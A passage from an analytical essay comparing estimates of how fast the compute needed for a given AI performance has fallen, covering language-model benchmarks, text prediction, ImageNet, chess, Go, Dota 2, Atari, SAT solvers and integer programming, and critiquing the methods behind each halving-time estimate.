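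The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers but have published very little on scaling up LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM's slope and so shrink the extrapolated gain.

A 2026 revision of the MIT paper partly answers these objections. It reports that two-layer LSTMs did worse than the original one-layer networks at every scale, so the number of layers does not explain the result. It also tests what happens if the difference between the slopes is 25% smaller or larger than measured. The revision estimates a 3,360-fold total gain by 2023, about half the original figure. The next table converts the revised results into halving times over the same eleven years.

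| Difference between the slopes | Total gain by 2023 | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 3,360 times | 11 months |
| 25% smaller, with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged | 485 times | 15 months |
| 25% larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged | 35,860 times | 9 months |
| 25% smaller, with the equation's other constants unchanged | 17 times | 32 months |
| 25% larger, with the equation's other constants unchanged | 2.16 million times | 6 months |

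The second and third rows are the more reasonable test because they change the slopes but keep the losses that Gundlach and colleagues measured at 10¹⁶ operations, whereas the last two rows contradict those measurements. A range of 9 to 15 months is fairly narrow for such a long extrapolation, because a halving time depends on the logarithm of the gain. However, the test assumes straight lines, so it can't show what would happen if the LSTM's or the Transformer's line bent between 10¹⁷ and 10²³ operations.

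Other critics think the paper understates the effect of scale. It puts the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only part of the network for each token, at 2 times. In *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter cites experiments that imply a gain of 3 times when an eighth of the network is active and 6 times when a thirty-second is. The commenter argues that many comparisons miss part of the gain because these models need more training text per active parameter than ordinary ones.

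Forethought cites two other studies, one with a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and one with a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The gains differ in size, but in both studies they grow with compute. Replacing the 2-fold gain with the 7-fold one would shorten the 7-month halving time in the earlier table only to about 6 months. The change matters more for the argument about causes, because the largest gain that the paper treats as constant would then depend on scale too.

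### Better text or better algorithms

The MIT experiments used the same web text to train every network, so they don't measure any gain from better data. Developers have put a great deal of work into their training text since 2019. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, mostly on web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted for. Newer collections draw on far more of the web, and developers use trained classifiers to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

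*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) combines training methods from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a more recent open model, with data sets from the same period. Most of the measured gain came from the data. According to the essay, it would be naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

Better data reduces the compute needed for a given performance, so it shortens a measured halving time even if the algorithms stay the same. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most common web data sets differed in training efficiency by no more than a factor of three, while the developers of one new data set reported a tenfold gain. Multiplying the original 6,930-fold total by three would shorten its halving time from 10 months to 9, and multiplying it by ten would shorten it to 8, the same as Ho and colleagues' estimate.

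Progress can look slow when measured at a fixed and fairly low target, such as GPT-2's performance. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, while the original cost roughly $43,000 seven years earlier. The cost fell 600-fold, halving every 9 months, but much of that fall did not come from algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that, roughly, cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, fitting the software to the hardware 2.5, better data 8 and better learning algorithms 5.

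Only the last two reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it by a factor of 40, which gives a halving time of 16 months. The learning algorithms alone give a halving time of 36 months. Neither figure is a measurement, because the breakdown is a guess by someone who says they are not an expert in the subject. Both systems are Transformers, so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs, which accounts for most of the gain in the MIT extrapolation.

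## Language models scored on benchmarks

The 8-month halving time for text prediction leaves out much of what developers now do to improve their models. After the main training run, developers use post-training to teach a model to follow instructions or to reason through a problem step by step before answering. A model can get much better at mathematics this way without getting better at predicting Wikipedia articles. Later studies of algorithmic progress therefore use benchmark scores.

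No single benchmark can measure progress over a long period, because most become too easy for new models within months or a few years. Recent models get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, which tests whether they can tell what a pronoun refers to, so their scores don't show which model is better. OpenAI's earliest models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so it can't be used to rank them either. To compare models from different years, researchers need to put easy and hard tests on a common scale.

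### A common scale from overlapping tests

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind built such a scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025. They gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and assumed that

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

where σ is the S-shaped function from the ImageNet model. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 12%. Elo uses the same kind of curve, so a benchmark here plays the part of an opponent.

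The scale works because different models took some of the same tests. Suppose one model took an easy test and a medium one, and a newer model took the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how far apart the two models are, and their other scores then show how far apart the easy and hard tests are. Ho's team fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on fewer than four of them. They set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, because otherwise the scale could shift or stretch without changing the fit.

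On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The capability of the best models rises by about 0.55 units a year. A single number can't show that a model is stronger on some tasks than on others. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better than their capability predicts on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

### From capability to compute

To get a halving time, Ho's team had to work out how much of the gain came from extra compute. They assumed that

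*C* = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* measures how much compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168, so doubling compute adds 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.116 units. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 units a year. That is worth 2.55 doublings of compute, which gives a halving time of 4.7 months, or a sixfold fall each year.

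This method is hardware subtraction with capability units instead of Elo points, and it has the same weakness. The Llama 2 family gives a *k* of 0.20 and a halving time of 6 months, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and under 3 months. Ho's team could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker point out in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) that Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text. The larger models had more compute but no more data, which makes compute look less useful than it is when both grow together.

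Ho's team also tried several other methods.

| Method | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* from Llama families, most capable models | 6 times | 4.7 months | 2.1 months to no progress |
| *k* from Llama families, most efficient models | 9 times | 3.8 months | 2.3 to 7.6 months |
| *k* from all models, most capable models | 2.7 times | 8.4 months | 4.4 to 87 months |
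| Regression on compute and date together | 20 times | 2.8 months | 2.3 to 4.3 months |
| Frontier fits within narrow bands of capability | 10 times | 3.6 months | 1.4 to 12 months |

Taking *k* from all models probably makes progress look too slow because, as in the regression on chess programs, it attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute. The regression in the fourth row includes the date to separate the effects of compute and algorithms, but the two rose together, so its narrow range overstates how well it separates them. The frontier fits are erratic, with the compute needed falling threefold a year for capabilities between 0.9 and 1.2, and 400-fold a year between 1.2 and 1.5.

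### Two slower estimates

Whitfill and colleagues measured capability differently, using time horizons estimated by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The longest time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, 1% more training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%. At that rate, doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute, and doubling it every seven months takes 14 times the compute each year. Actual training compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of 3.5 for algorithms, or a halving time of 6.6 months (95% interval 2.3 to 12.5 months). The estimate includes gains from post-training, but the effect of compute was measured in only two model families.

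In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used a much larger sample of 809 models. They fitted scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, to training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between their first period, which ended in September 2023, and their last, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of those periods are 19.5 months apart, so the halving time is 6.7 months. On a mathematics benchmark the gain was 11-fold, which gives a halving time of 5.6 months.

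However, nearly all of the shared gain on MMLU-Pro appeared by the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and the fitted gain for the last period is slightly smaller. The margins of error are wide, but these results are hard to reconcile with steady progress. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across thousands of models. On four of six benchmarks, the best scores typical of a given compute budget stayed mostly stable from one generation to the next, while mathematics scores kept rising.

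### How few models set a fast rate

The fastest estimates come from Aaron Scher at MIRI, who made frontier fits for models released from 2023 to 2025. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate line at each score level, with levels five points apart. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year, a halving time of 3 months. The mean, weighted by his confidence in each level, was 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60, a halving time of 2 months.

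| Score | Models that reached it | Models that set the line | Period | Yearly fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70 times | 2 months |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6 times | 3.9 months |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 times | 3 months |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 times | 25 days |
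| 50 | 10 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1 times | 11 months |

At a score of 10, only three of the 67 models affect the result. The first, GPT-4, scored 21.5 and probably used far more compute than a score of 10 required, so the line starts too high. Scher tested the fit by removing one model at a time and working out the new record holders. Depending on which model he removed, the yearly fall in compute needed ranged from 1.15-fold (a halving time of nearly five years) to 10 million-fold (a halving time of 16 days).

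The halving time of 25 days at a score of 45 happens to equal the figure for Dota 2, and it is no more reliable as a long-term rate. The series at 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with much less compute, according to the estimates. Scher acknowledges that a week's research did not produce that saving. Without the 45-point level, the weighted mean would fall from 57-fold to about 25-fold, while the median would barely change. The 3-month halving time based on the median is therefore much more reliable than the 2-month one based on the mean.

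Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with an eleventh of the training compute, which gives a halving time of 2.2 months. At least both models come from the same developer, so differences between laboratories don't distort the estimate.

### Prices measure something else

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, using data from April 2024 to October 2025. For the models that offered the best scores for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the fall ranged from 1.7-fold a year for the weakest models to 31-fold for the strongest.

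Prices also fall when companies accept lower profits or buy better chips. To reduce the effect of changing profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year, a halving time of 7.6 months.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with the 8-month halving time for text prediction and with a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a fourfold improvement a year, which is a halving time of 6 months. The close agreement is probably a coincidence, because the price estimate concerns the cost of using a model, not of training it.

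### What counts as an algorithm

Most of these methods attribute to algorithms whatever improvement the recorded compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that economists estimate productivity in the same way, by measuring the growth that labour and capital don't explain. Anything missing from the compute figures is therefore counted as algorithmic progress.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, can make training look more efficient than it is if the larger model's compute is left out. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of BERT, an earlier language model, and took 3% of the compute to train. Counting only that 3% gives a 33-fold gain, or five halvings, but DistilBERT needed BERT to learn from, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute.

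Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among large developers, but this estimate has the same problem. The series ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and retraining the result on the original's outputs. The compute listed for Minitron 4B is only about enough for the retraining.

Ho's team left out models they knew to be distilled. Including them changed the estimated yearly fall in compute needed only from sixfold to fivefold, but developers often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models may have been in both samples. Scher deliberately included distilled models because a company trying to catch up can learn from existing models. That makes sense for predicting how fast others will catch up, but it doesn't show how much compute a laboratory would need to reach the same score without a stronger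 model to copy.

Better training data counts as algorithmic progress too. In his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. A tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho thinks much of the gain came from data, including carefully filtered text and examples written by other models, and he prefers the term "software progress". The rest may come from methods that save more compute at larger scales. Data explains better than those methods do why models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

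### Differences between laboratories

Laboratories also differ in efficiency at any given date. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers need up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score. Even within one company, after allowing for release date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. In a frontier fit, such gaps can look like progress, as they did with Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

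Whitfill argues that progress could be up to nine times slower than the text prediction study estimated. In that study, the rate of progress in using data is the yearly improvement divided by β, which measures how much extra text helps. Experiments with fixed algorithms give a β of about 0.37, while the study's fit to published models gives about 0.04. If 0.37 is right, dividing by 0.04 makes progress look about nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the experiments and the study could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the size of the models in their data.

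Benchmark estimates largely avoid this error if they measure the effect of compute within model families, because models in a family share the same algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used this method in later work, and the longest halving time in their interval was 12.5 months. That is far shorter than the six years that a ninefold correction would imply for text prediction, so the full correction is unlikely for recent models. Comparing different laboratories' best models can still distort the rate.

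### Missing compute and training for the test

Few developers publish how much compute they use for post-training, and Scher's data mostly omit it. He thinks it was under 10% of the compute used in the main run for most of his models, but Grok 4 used much more. Leaving it out makes recent models look more efficient than they are, especially since early reasoning models improved on some benchmarks about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute.

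Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote about seven times as many tokens as Qwen2.5-72B on the same tests. But it uses about 3 billion parameters per token, compared with 72 billion for Qwen2.5-72B, so it may still have done less arithmetic overall. For other pairs, some of the compute saved in training may be spent when the model answers, as happened in poker. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models for this reason.

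Developers may also train for the benchmarks, which raises scores more than general ability. To test this, Ho's team compared benchmarks that leading laboratories report with ones they don't. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the first group, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier and could be due to chance. This suggests that training for the benchmarks accounts for little of the measured progress, though a model could still do worse in ordinary use than on either group of benchmarks.

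### Ho's best guess

After reviewing these problems for Epoch AI, Ho estimated progress at about 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. That is a halving time of about 3.6 months (range 2.1 to 12 months). He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

Ho believes that progress is at least several-fold a year mainly because the results of different methods are all consistent with it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the benchmark studies draw on Epoch AI's compute estimates and two of them take the effect of compute partly from Llama 3.1. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that took about the same compute to train but scored much higher on a general knowledge test. This implies that the compute needed falls 2- to 5-fold each year, a halving time of 5 to 12 months. A halving time under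 a year seems well supported, but there is little evidence that it is 3.6 months rather than 6 or 7.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the group's research up to September 2026, contains no newer estimate of the yearly rate. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed the statistical method it uses to calculate its Capabilities Index, the regularly updated version of the common scale, so a new estimate would be based on revised scores.

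## The domains compared over the same years and by the same method

Published halving times run from 25 days to several years, but the studies differ in period, method and what they count, as well as in subject. The table lists the main estimates. Where a study gives only an efficiency gain or a share of progress, the halving time is calculated from that figure with the formulas used earlier. For chess, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a paper from Epoch AI, finds that the efficiency of the Stockfish engine grew by 55% a year. That is a halving time of 15 months if the rate is continuous, or 19 months if it compounds once a year.

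| Domain | Source | Years | Quantity counted | Method | Halving time | Published interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Grace | four decades to 2013 | playing compute | hardware subtraction | about 24 months | none |
| Chess | Hippke | about 25 years to 2021 | playing compute | pair | 31 months, or under 12 if the old engine gets the extra compute | none |
| Chess | Hippke | 2013–2021 | playing compute | pair | 19 months | under a month either way |
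| Chess | *Estimating Idea Production* | series that includes 2020 | playing compute | Elo gains converted to compute | 15 to 19 months | none |
| Go | Grace | three decades to 2013 | playing compute | hardware subtraction | about 24 months | none |
| Go | Hernandez and Brown | 2017–2018 | training compute | pair | 4 months | none |
| Go | Wu | 2017–2019 | training compute | pair | 3 to 5 months | none |
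| Dota 2 | Hernandez and Brown | 2019 | training compute | pair | 25 days | none |
| Atari | Dorner | 2015–2020 | samples | frontier fit | 10 to 18 months | none |
| Atari | Schwarzer and colleagues | 2015–2023 | samples | pair | 11 to 14 months | none |
| Atari | Schwarzer and colleagues | 2021–2023 | GPU-hours | pair | at most 9 months | none |
| Control from states | Dorner | 2015–2020 | samples | frontier fit | 5 to 24 months | none |
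| Control from pixels | Dorner | 2018–2020 | samples | frontier fit | 4 to 9 months | none |
| Poker | Brown and colleagues | 2015–2018 | compute before play | pair | 2.6 months | none |
| ImageNet | Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | training compute | frontier fit | 16 months | none |
| ImageNet | Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | training compute | statistical model | 9 months | 3.6 to 25 months |
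| Translation | Hernandez and Brown | 2014–2017 | training compute | pair | 6 months | none |
| Translation | Hernandez and Brown | 2016–2017 | training compute | pair | 4 months | none |
| Text prediction | Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | training compute | statistical model | 8 months | 4.5 to 14 months, later widened to 2 to 20 |
| Text prediction | Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | training compute | extrapolated experiments | 10 to 11 months | none |
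| Language benchmarks | Ho and colleagues | to 2025 | training compute | subtraction of the effect of compute | 4.7 months | 2.1 months to no progress |
| Language benchmarks | Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 2019–2025 | training compute | subtraction of the effect of compute | 6.6 months | 2.3 to 12.5 months |
| Language benchmarks | Mertens and colleagues | 2023–2025 | training compute | statistical model | 6.7 months | none for the halving time |
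| Language benchmarks | Scher | 2023–2025 | training compute | frontier fit | 3 months | none |

### Periods of the same length

Go and translation both have a halving time of 4 months when each figure comes from two systems about a year apart. Dota 2 has a much shorter halving time because Hernandez and Brown calculated it over two months, compared with twelve for the others. Its gain was the smallest of the three. The fivefold saving in Dota 2 is 2.3 halvings, compared with 3 for Go and 3.2 for the step from Google's translation system GNMT to the Transformer.

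This problem affects pair estimates in general. Researchers usually report a pair of systems because the newer one is clearly more efficient, and a fivefold gain over *t* months gives a halving time of *t* / 2.3. A short period between two notable systems therefore almost guarantees a short halving time.

We can test this with ImageNet by treating each step between the six networks in its seven-year record as a separate pair. AlexNet needed 266.1 units of training compute to reach the target accuracy and GoogLeNet needed 61.4. The gain is 266.1 / 61.4 = 4.33, or 2.12 halvings. GoogLeNet appeared 27 months after AlexNet, so the halving time is 27 / 2.12 = 12.8 months. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

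| Step | Dates | Months | Gain | Halvings | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to GoogLeNet | June 2012 to September 2014 | 27 | 4.33 times | 2.12 | 13 months |
| GoogLeNet to MobileNet | September 2014 to April 2017 | 31 | 2.56 times | 1.36 | 23 months |
| MobileNet to ShuffleNet | April to July 2017 | 3 | 1.86 times | 0.90 | 3.4 months |
| ShuffleNet to ShuffleNet v2 | July 2017 to June 2018 | 11 | 1.19 times | 0.26 | 43 months |
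| ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet | June 2018 to May 2019 | 11 | 1.80 times | 0.85 | 13 months |

The halving time ranges from 3.4 to 43 months even when the benchmark, target and method stay the same. If MobileNet and ShuffleNet were the only published pair, image classification would appear to have improved slightly faster than Go.

These figures use the months in OpenAI's public list of efficient systems. Dating the networks by year alone would shorten the first step to 24 months and its halving time to 11 months. The three-month step is the most sensitive to dates. An error of one month either way would change its halving time to between 2.2 and 4.5 months. The last step is uncertain because training is counted in whole epochs (passes through the training images). EfficientNet needed four, but it may have reached the target soon after the third, which would make the halving time closer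 to 9 months than 13.

The steps all start and end at a record, so they don't show how much progress an ordinary year brought. We can instead take every twelve-month period between June 2012 and May 2019 and compare the record at the start with the record at the end. In nearly half of these periods the record did not change, so they have no halving time. The best period begins just before MobileNet's release and includes ShuffleNet. The record improved 4.8-fold in that year, a halving time of 5.3 months. A study of only that year would put ImageNet close to translation and Go.

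The next table groups estimates from different fields by the length of the period they cover. It includes the language models GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out about a month apart and differ fivefold in training compute.

| Length of period | Games | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 months | Dota 2: 25 days | GPT-5 against Grok 4: 13 days; MobileNet to ShuffleNet: 3.4 months |
| 9 to 15 months | Go: 3 to 5 months | GNMT to Transformer: 3 to 4 months; two ImageNet steps: 13 and 43 months |
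| 27 to 36 months | Poker: 2.6 months | Seq2Seq to Transformer: 6 months; two ImageNet steps: 13 and 23 months |
| 7 to 8 years | Chess: 19 months; Atari, in samples: 11 to 14 months | ImageNet: 15 to 16 months |

Both columns have very short halving times in the top row and halving times of a year or more in the bottom row. Within rows, games do not have consistently shorter halving times. The main exception is poker, which has by far the shortest halving time in its row, though part of that saving came from moving computation from preparation to play. The 13 days for GPT-5 are probably no more meaningful than the 25 days for Dota 2, but halving times measured in days are not unique to games.

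Chess also has months of fast progress. Stockfish gained 90 Elo points from its first neural network in August 2020, which is equivalent to nine-tenths of a doubling of compute by the conversion in *Estimating Idea Production*. Assigning the whole gain to that month would give a halving time of about five weeks, compared with a long-run figure for chess of 15 to 19 months.

### The same years

Four tasks have estimates that cover most of the years from 2012 to 2021. These estimates use two kinds of method, which the table shows separately.

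| Task | Years | From comparing systems at a fixed performance | From a statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2013–2021 | 19 months | none |
| Atari, in samples | 2015–2020 | 10 to 18 months | none |
| ImageNet | 2012–2019 and 2012–2022 | 16 months | 9 months |
| Text prediction | 2012–2023 | none | 8 months |

Much of the table's order, with text prediction fastest and chess slowest, comes from differences in method. That order is the opposite of what the figures for Go and Dota 2 suggest. ImageNet is the only task with both kinds of estimate, and its two figures differ by nearly a factor of two. When we compare estimates made by the same method, chess is slightly slower than ImageNet (19 months against 16), Atari has estimates both faster and slower than ImageNet's, and ImageNet and text prediction are almost level (9 months against 8). Dorner also concluded that sample efficiency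 in reinforcement learning had improved at a rate comparable to algorithmic efficiency elsewhere in deep learning.

Nobody appears to have fitted this kind of statistical model, with separate terms for compute and date, to a game, so we can't say whether progress in chess would also look twice as fast by that method.

For the decades before 2013, the comparison has to use older kinds of software. Grace included several unrelated to games, among them mixed integer programming and the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT). Mixed integer programming finds the best values for a set of quantities when some must be whole numbers, as in planning how many units a factory should make. In SAT, a program called a solver looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Both suit a comparison with chess because the programs search through possibilities using rules that people wrote, and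 because researchers measure the computation needed to run them.

| Task | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed integer programming | 1991–2007 | about 12 months |
| Simulations of magnetic materials | 1970–1995 | 13 months |
| Chess | four decades to 2013 | about 24 months |
| Go | three decades to 2013 | about 24 months |
| SAT, from contest times | 2007–2011 | 2 to 5 years |
| SAT, from the survey's summary | 2007–2011 | 5 to 14 years |

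Games are in the middle. The integer programming figure comes from tests of successive versions of the commercial solver CPLEX on 1,852 practical problems, apparently on the same hardware. Hernandez and Brown later extended the analysis to 21 years and a second solver, Gurobi, and found that speed doubled every 13 months. The total speedup was about 500,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law over the same period.

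There are reasons to be cautious about that rate. The chief executive of Gurobi's developer designed the benchmark and had an interest in showing fast progress. The tests also stopped any search after 30,000 seconds and recorded that as the solving time. Older solvers probably hit the limit more often, which would make the measured speedup too small. Grace adds that people drew attention to integer programming because it had improved so much. The same is true of simulations of magnetic materials, where algorithms contributed a factor of ten million in 25 years. That example comes from a report written to win support for large-scale simulation.

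The SAT figures instead use problems from a regular contest. The survey's summary puts the gain at 5 to 15% a year, but its tables show solving times falling by 12 to 29% a year, depending on the type of problem. The first range implies a halving time of 5 to 14 years, and the second implies 2 to 5 years, which is still no faster than chess.

Halving times measured over short periods are also unstable in the contest data. On industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive contests, the average solving time fell to 75% of its earlier value between 2007 and 2009, and to 41% between 2009 and 2011. The halving time was therefore 58 months in the first period and 19 months in the second. The organisers changed their machines in 2011, but Grace thinks the difference is too large for the hardware to explain.

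Halving times were shorter for harder problems. They were about seven years for problems that originally took under a second and about two and a half years for those that took more than 100 seconds. A comparison between fields can easily be misleading if one field's estimate uses hard problems and the other's uses easy ones.

Retrospective examples suggest much faster progress in SAT than the contests do. The researcher João Marques-Silva chose a set of problems to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. One took 1,805 seconds with a 1994 solver and 0.11 seconds with a 1996 solver. As a pair estimate, that gives a halving time of 1.7 months, although it is unclear whether both solvers ran on the same machine. A single well-chosen problem can therefore make progress in SAT look faster than in Go, even though SAT is one of the slowest fields in the survey when measured by contest results.

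The 24-month halving times for chess and Go both follow from an even split between hardware and software progress, so they should not count as two separate measurements. Any field with that split gets a halving time of about 24 months. Grace reports much the same split for physics simulations, and *Estimating Idea Production* derives a two-year figure for SAT solvers from 1997 to 2018 in the same way, starting from a study which found that algorithms had at least as much impact as hardware. These figures mostly repeat Moore's law, so they are too coarse to show whether one field progressed somewhat faster than another.

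### The same quantity

The estimates measure three different quantities. Halving times look shorter for games than for the other domains in training compute and perhaps in samples, but not in the compute needed to run a system.

| Quantity | Games and control tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to train the system | Dota 2: 25 days; poker: 2.6 months; Go: 3 to 5 months | Language benchmarks: 3 to 7 months; translation: 4 and 6 months; text prediction: 8 to 11 months; ImageNet: 9 or 16 months |
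| Compute to run the system | Chess: 15 to 31 months in most estimates; Go before 2013: about 24 months | Integer programming: 12 to 13 months; ImageNet: 13 to 15 months; SAT: 2 years or more |
| Samples | Atari: 10 to 18 months; control tasks: 4 to 24 months | ImageNet: about 28 months, but very uncertain |

If we allow only training compute, chess drops out, and so do the older Go figures and nearly all the work on Atari. One Atari comparison counts GPU-hours, which depend partly on the hardware. Poker stays in only if we ignore the search that the newer program does during play. That leaves Go and Dota 2, whose evidence all dates from between October 2017 and July 2019. Restricting the comparison to training compute therefore excludes the games with long records, and it makes progress in games look faster partly by removing the slower figures.

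The second row compares longer records for games and other tasks. ImageNet's halving time is 13 months over three and a half years and 15 months over five years. Stockfish's is a little slower, at 19 months over eight years. An important exception is the old chess engine Rebel, which gives a halving time of under 12 months when it receives extra compute to match a newer engine. But the ImageNet figures measure how little compute a newer network needs to match an older one. Measured that way, the same pair of chess engines gives a halving time of 31 months.

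No one seems to have published a halving time for the number of samples needed on ImageNet, but we can derive one from the statistical model of Erdil and Besiroglu. Their equation adds 0.019 to effective data for each year of progress, and 0.063 × ln 2 = 0.044 for each doubling of the number of training images. A year of research is therefore worth 0.019 / 0.044 = 0.43 doublings, so the number of images needed would halve about every 28 months. Atari agents improved faster than that, although a video game frame and a labelled photograph are very different kinds of sample. The interval for the yearly term also includes zero, which would mean no progress. If the true value were at the top of the interval and the effect of extra images stayed the same, the halving time would be about 6 months.

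### Differences and margins of error

Four of the studies give a statistical interval for the halving time, all for images or language. Hippke's margin for chess covers the measurement of one pair of engines, and doesn't show how much the rate varies between periods. Dorner reports how the Atari estimates change with the method, but gives no confidence intervals. So we can check the game figures only against intervals from other fields.

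The interval for ImageNet runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months. The estimates for Stockfish, Atari and the original Go comparison fall inside it, as do those for translation and text prediction. Dota 2's 25 days, poker's 2.6 months and the fastest readings of the comparison between KataGo and earlier Go programs are below it, but so is Scher's 3 months for language benchmarks. Hippke's 31 months for chess is above it.

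Individual ImageNet steps also fall outside this interval, with halving times as short as 3.4 months and as long as 43, so a result outside it does not show that a field is different. The interval describes the average rate over a decade, while each pair describes one particular stretch. The Dota 2 result should be compared with the range of results from other two-month periods, but nobody has enough data on Dota 2 to calculate that range.

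The intervals are also too wide to prove that the fields are alike. If the logarithms of the halving times for ImageNet and text prediction have independent, normally distributed errors that match their published 95% intervals, the two halving times would have to differ by a factor of about three for the difference to be statistically significant. That factor is based on the original interval for text prediction, and would be larger with the later, wider one. If two fields both had intervals as wide as ImageNet's, their halving times would have to differ fourfold. A game could have improved twice as fast as image classification for a decade without these methods detecting the difference.

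### One model applied to several fields

Epoch AI has compared fields with a single equation, though its aim was to learn how efficiency responds to research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* uses a model from the economics of growth:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software, *I* is the amount of research effort and *θ* is a constant. A larger β means that further gains become harder to find as efficiency rises. A larger λ means that adding researchers speeds up progress more. The ratio *r* = λ / β is called the returns to research.

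When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the first growth rate divided by the second. If *T*<sub>I</sub> is the time in which research effort doubles, the halving time is

*T* = *T*<sub>I</sub> / *r*

The returns parameter is therefore not a halving time, and a high value does not mean efficiency rose quickly. The next table lists the efficiency growth that Epoch AI used for each field. The research doubling times follow from the paper's simple ratios.

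| Field | Halving time | Yearly gain in efficiency | Research effort doubles every | Simple ratio | Fitted *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2.5 times | 13 months | 1.5 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2.1 times | 18 months | 1.7 | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 15 months | 1.7 times | 36 months | 2.4 | 0.8 (standard error 0.15) |
| SAT solvers | 24 months | 1.4 times | 100 months | 4.2 | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
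| Linear programming | 76 months | 1.1 times | 114 months | 1.5 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

SAT solvers have the highest returns on research effort, but their efficiency grew much more slowly than that of computer vision. The number of people publishing on SAT took more than eight years to double, so a modest gain in efficiency is a good return on the added effort. Computer vision improved faster largely because its research community doubled about every 13 months. A short halving time may therefore reflect how many people entered a field rather than the task itself.

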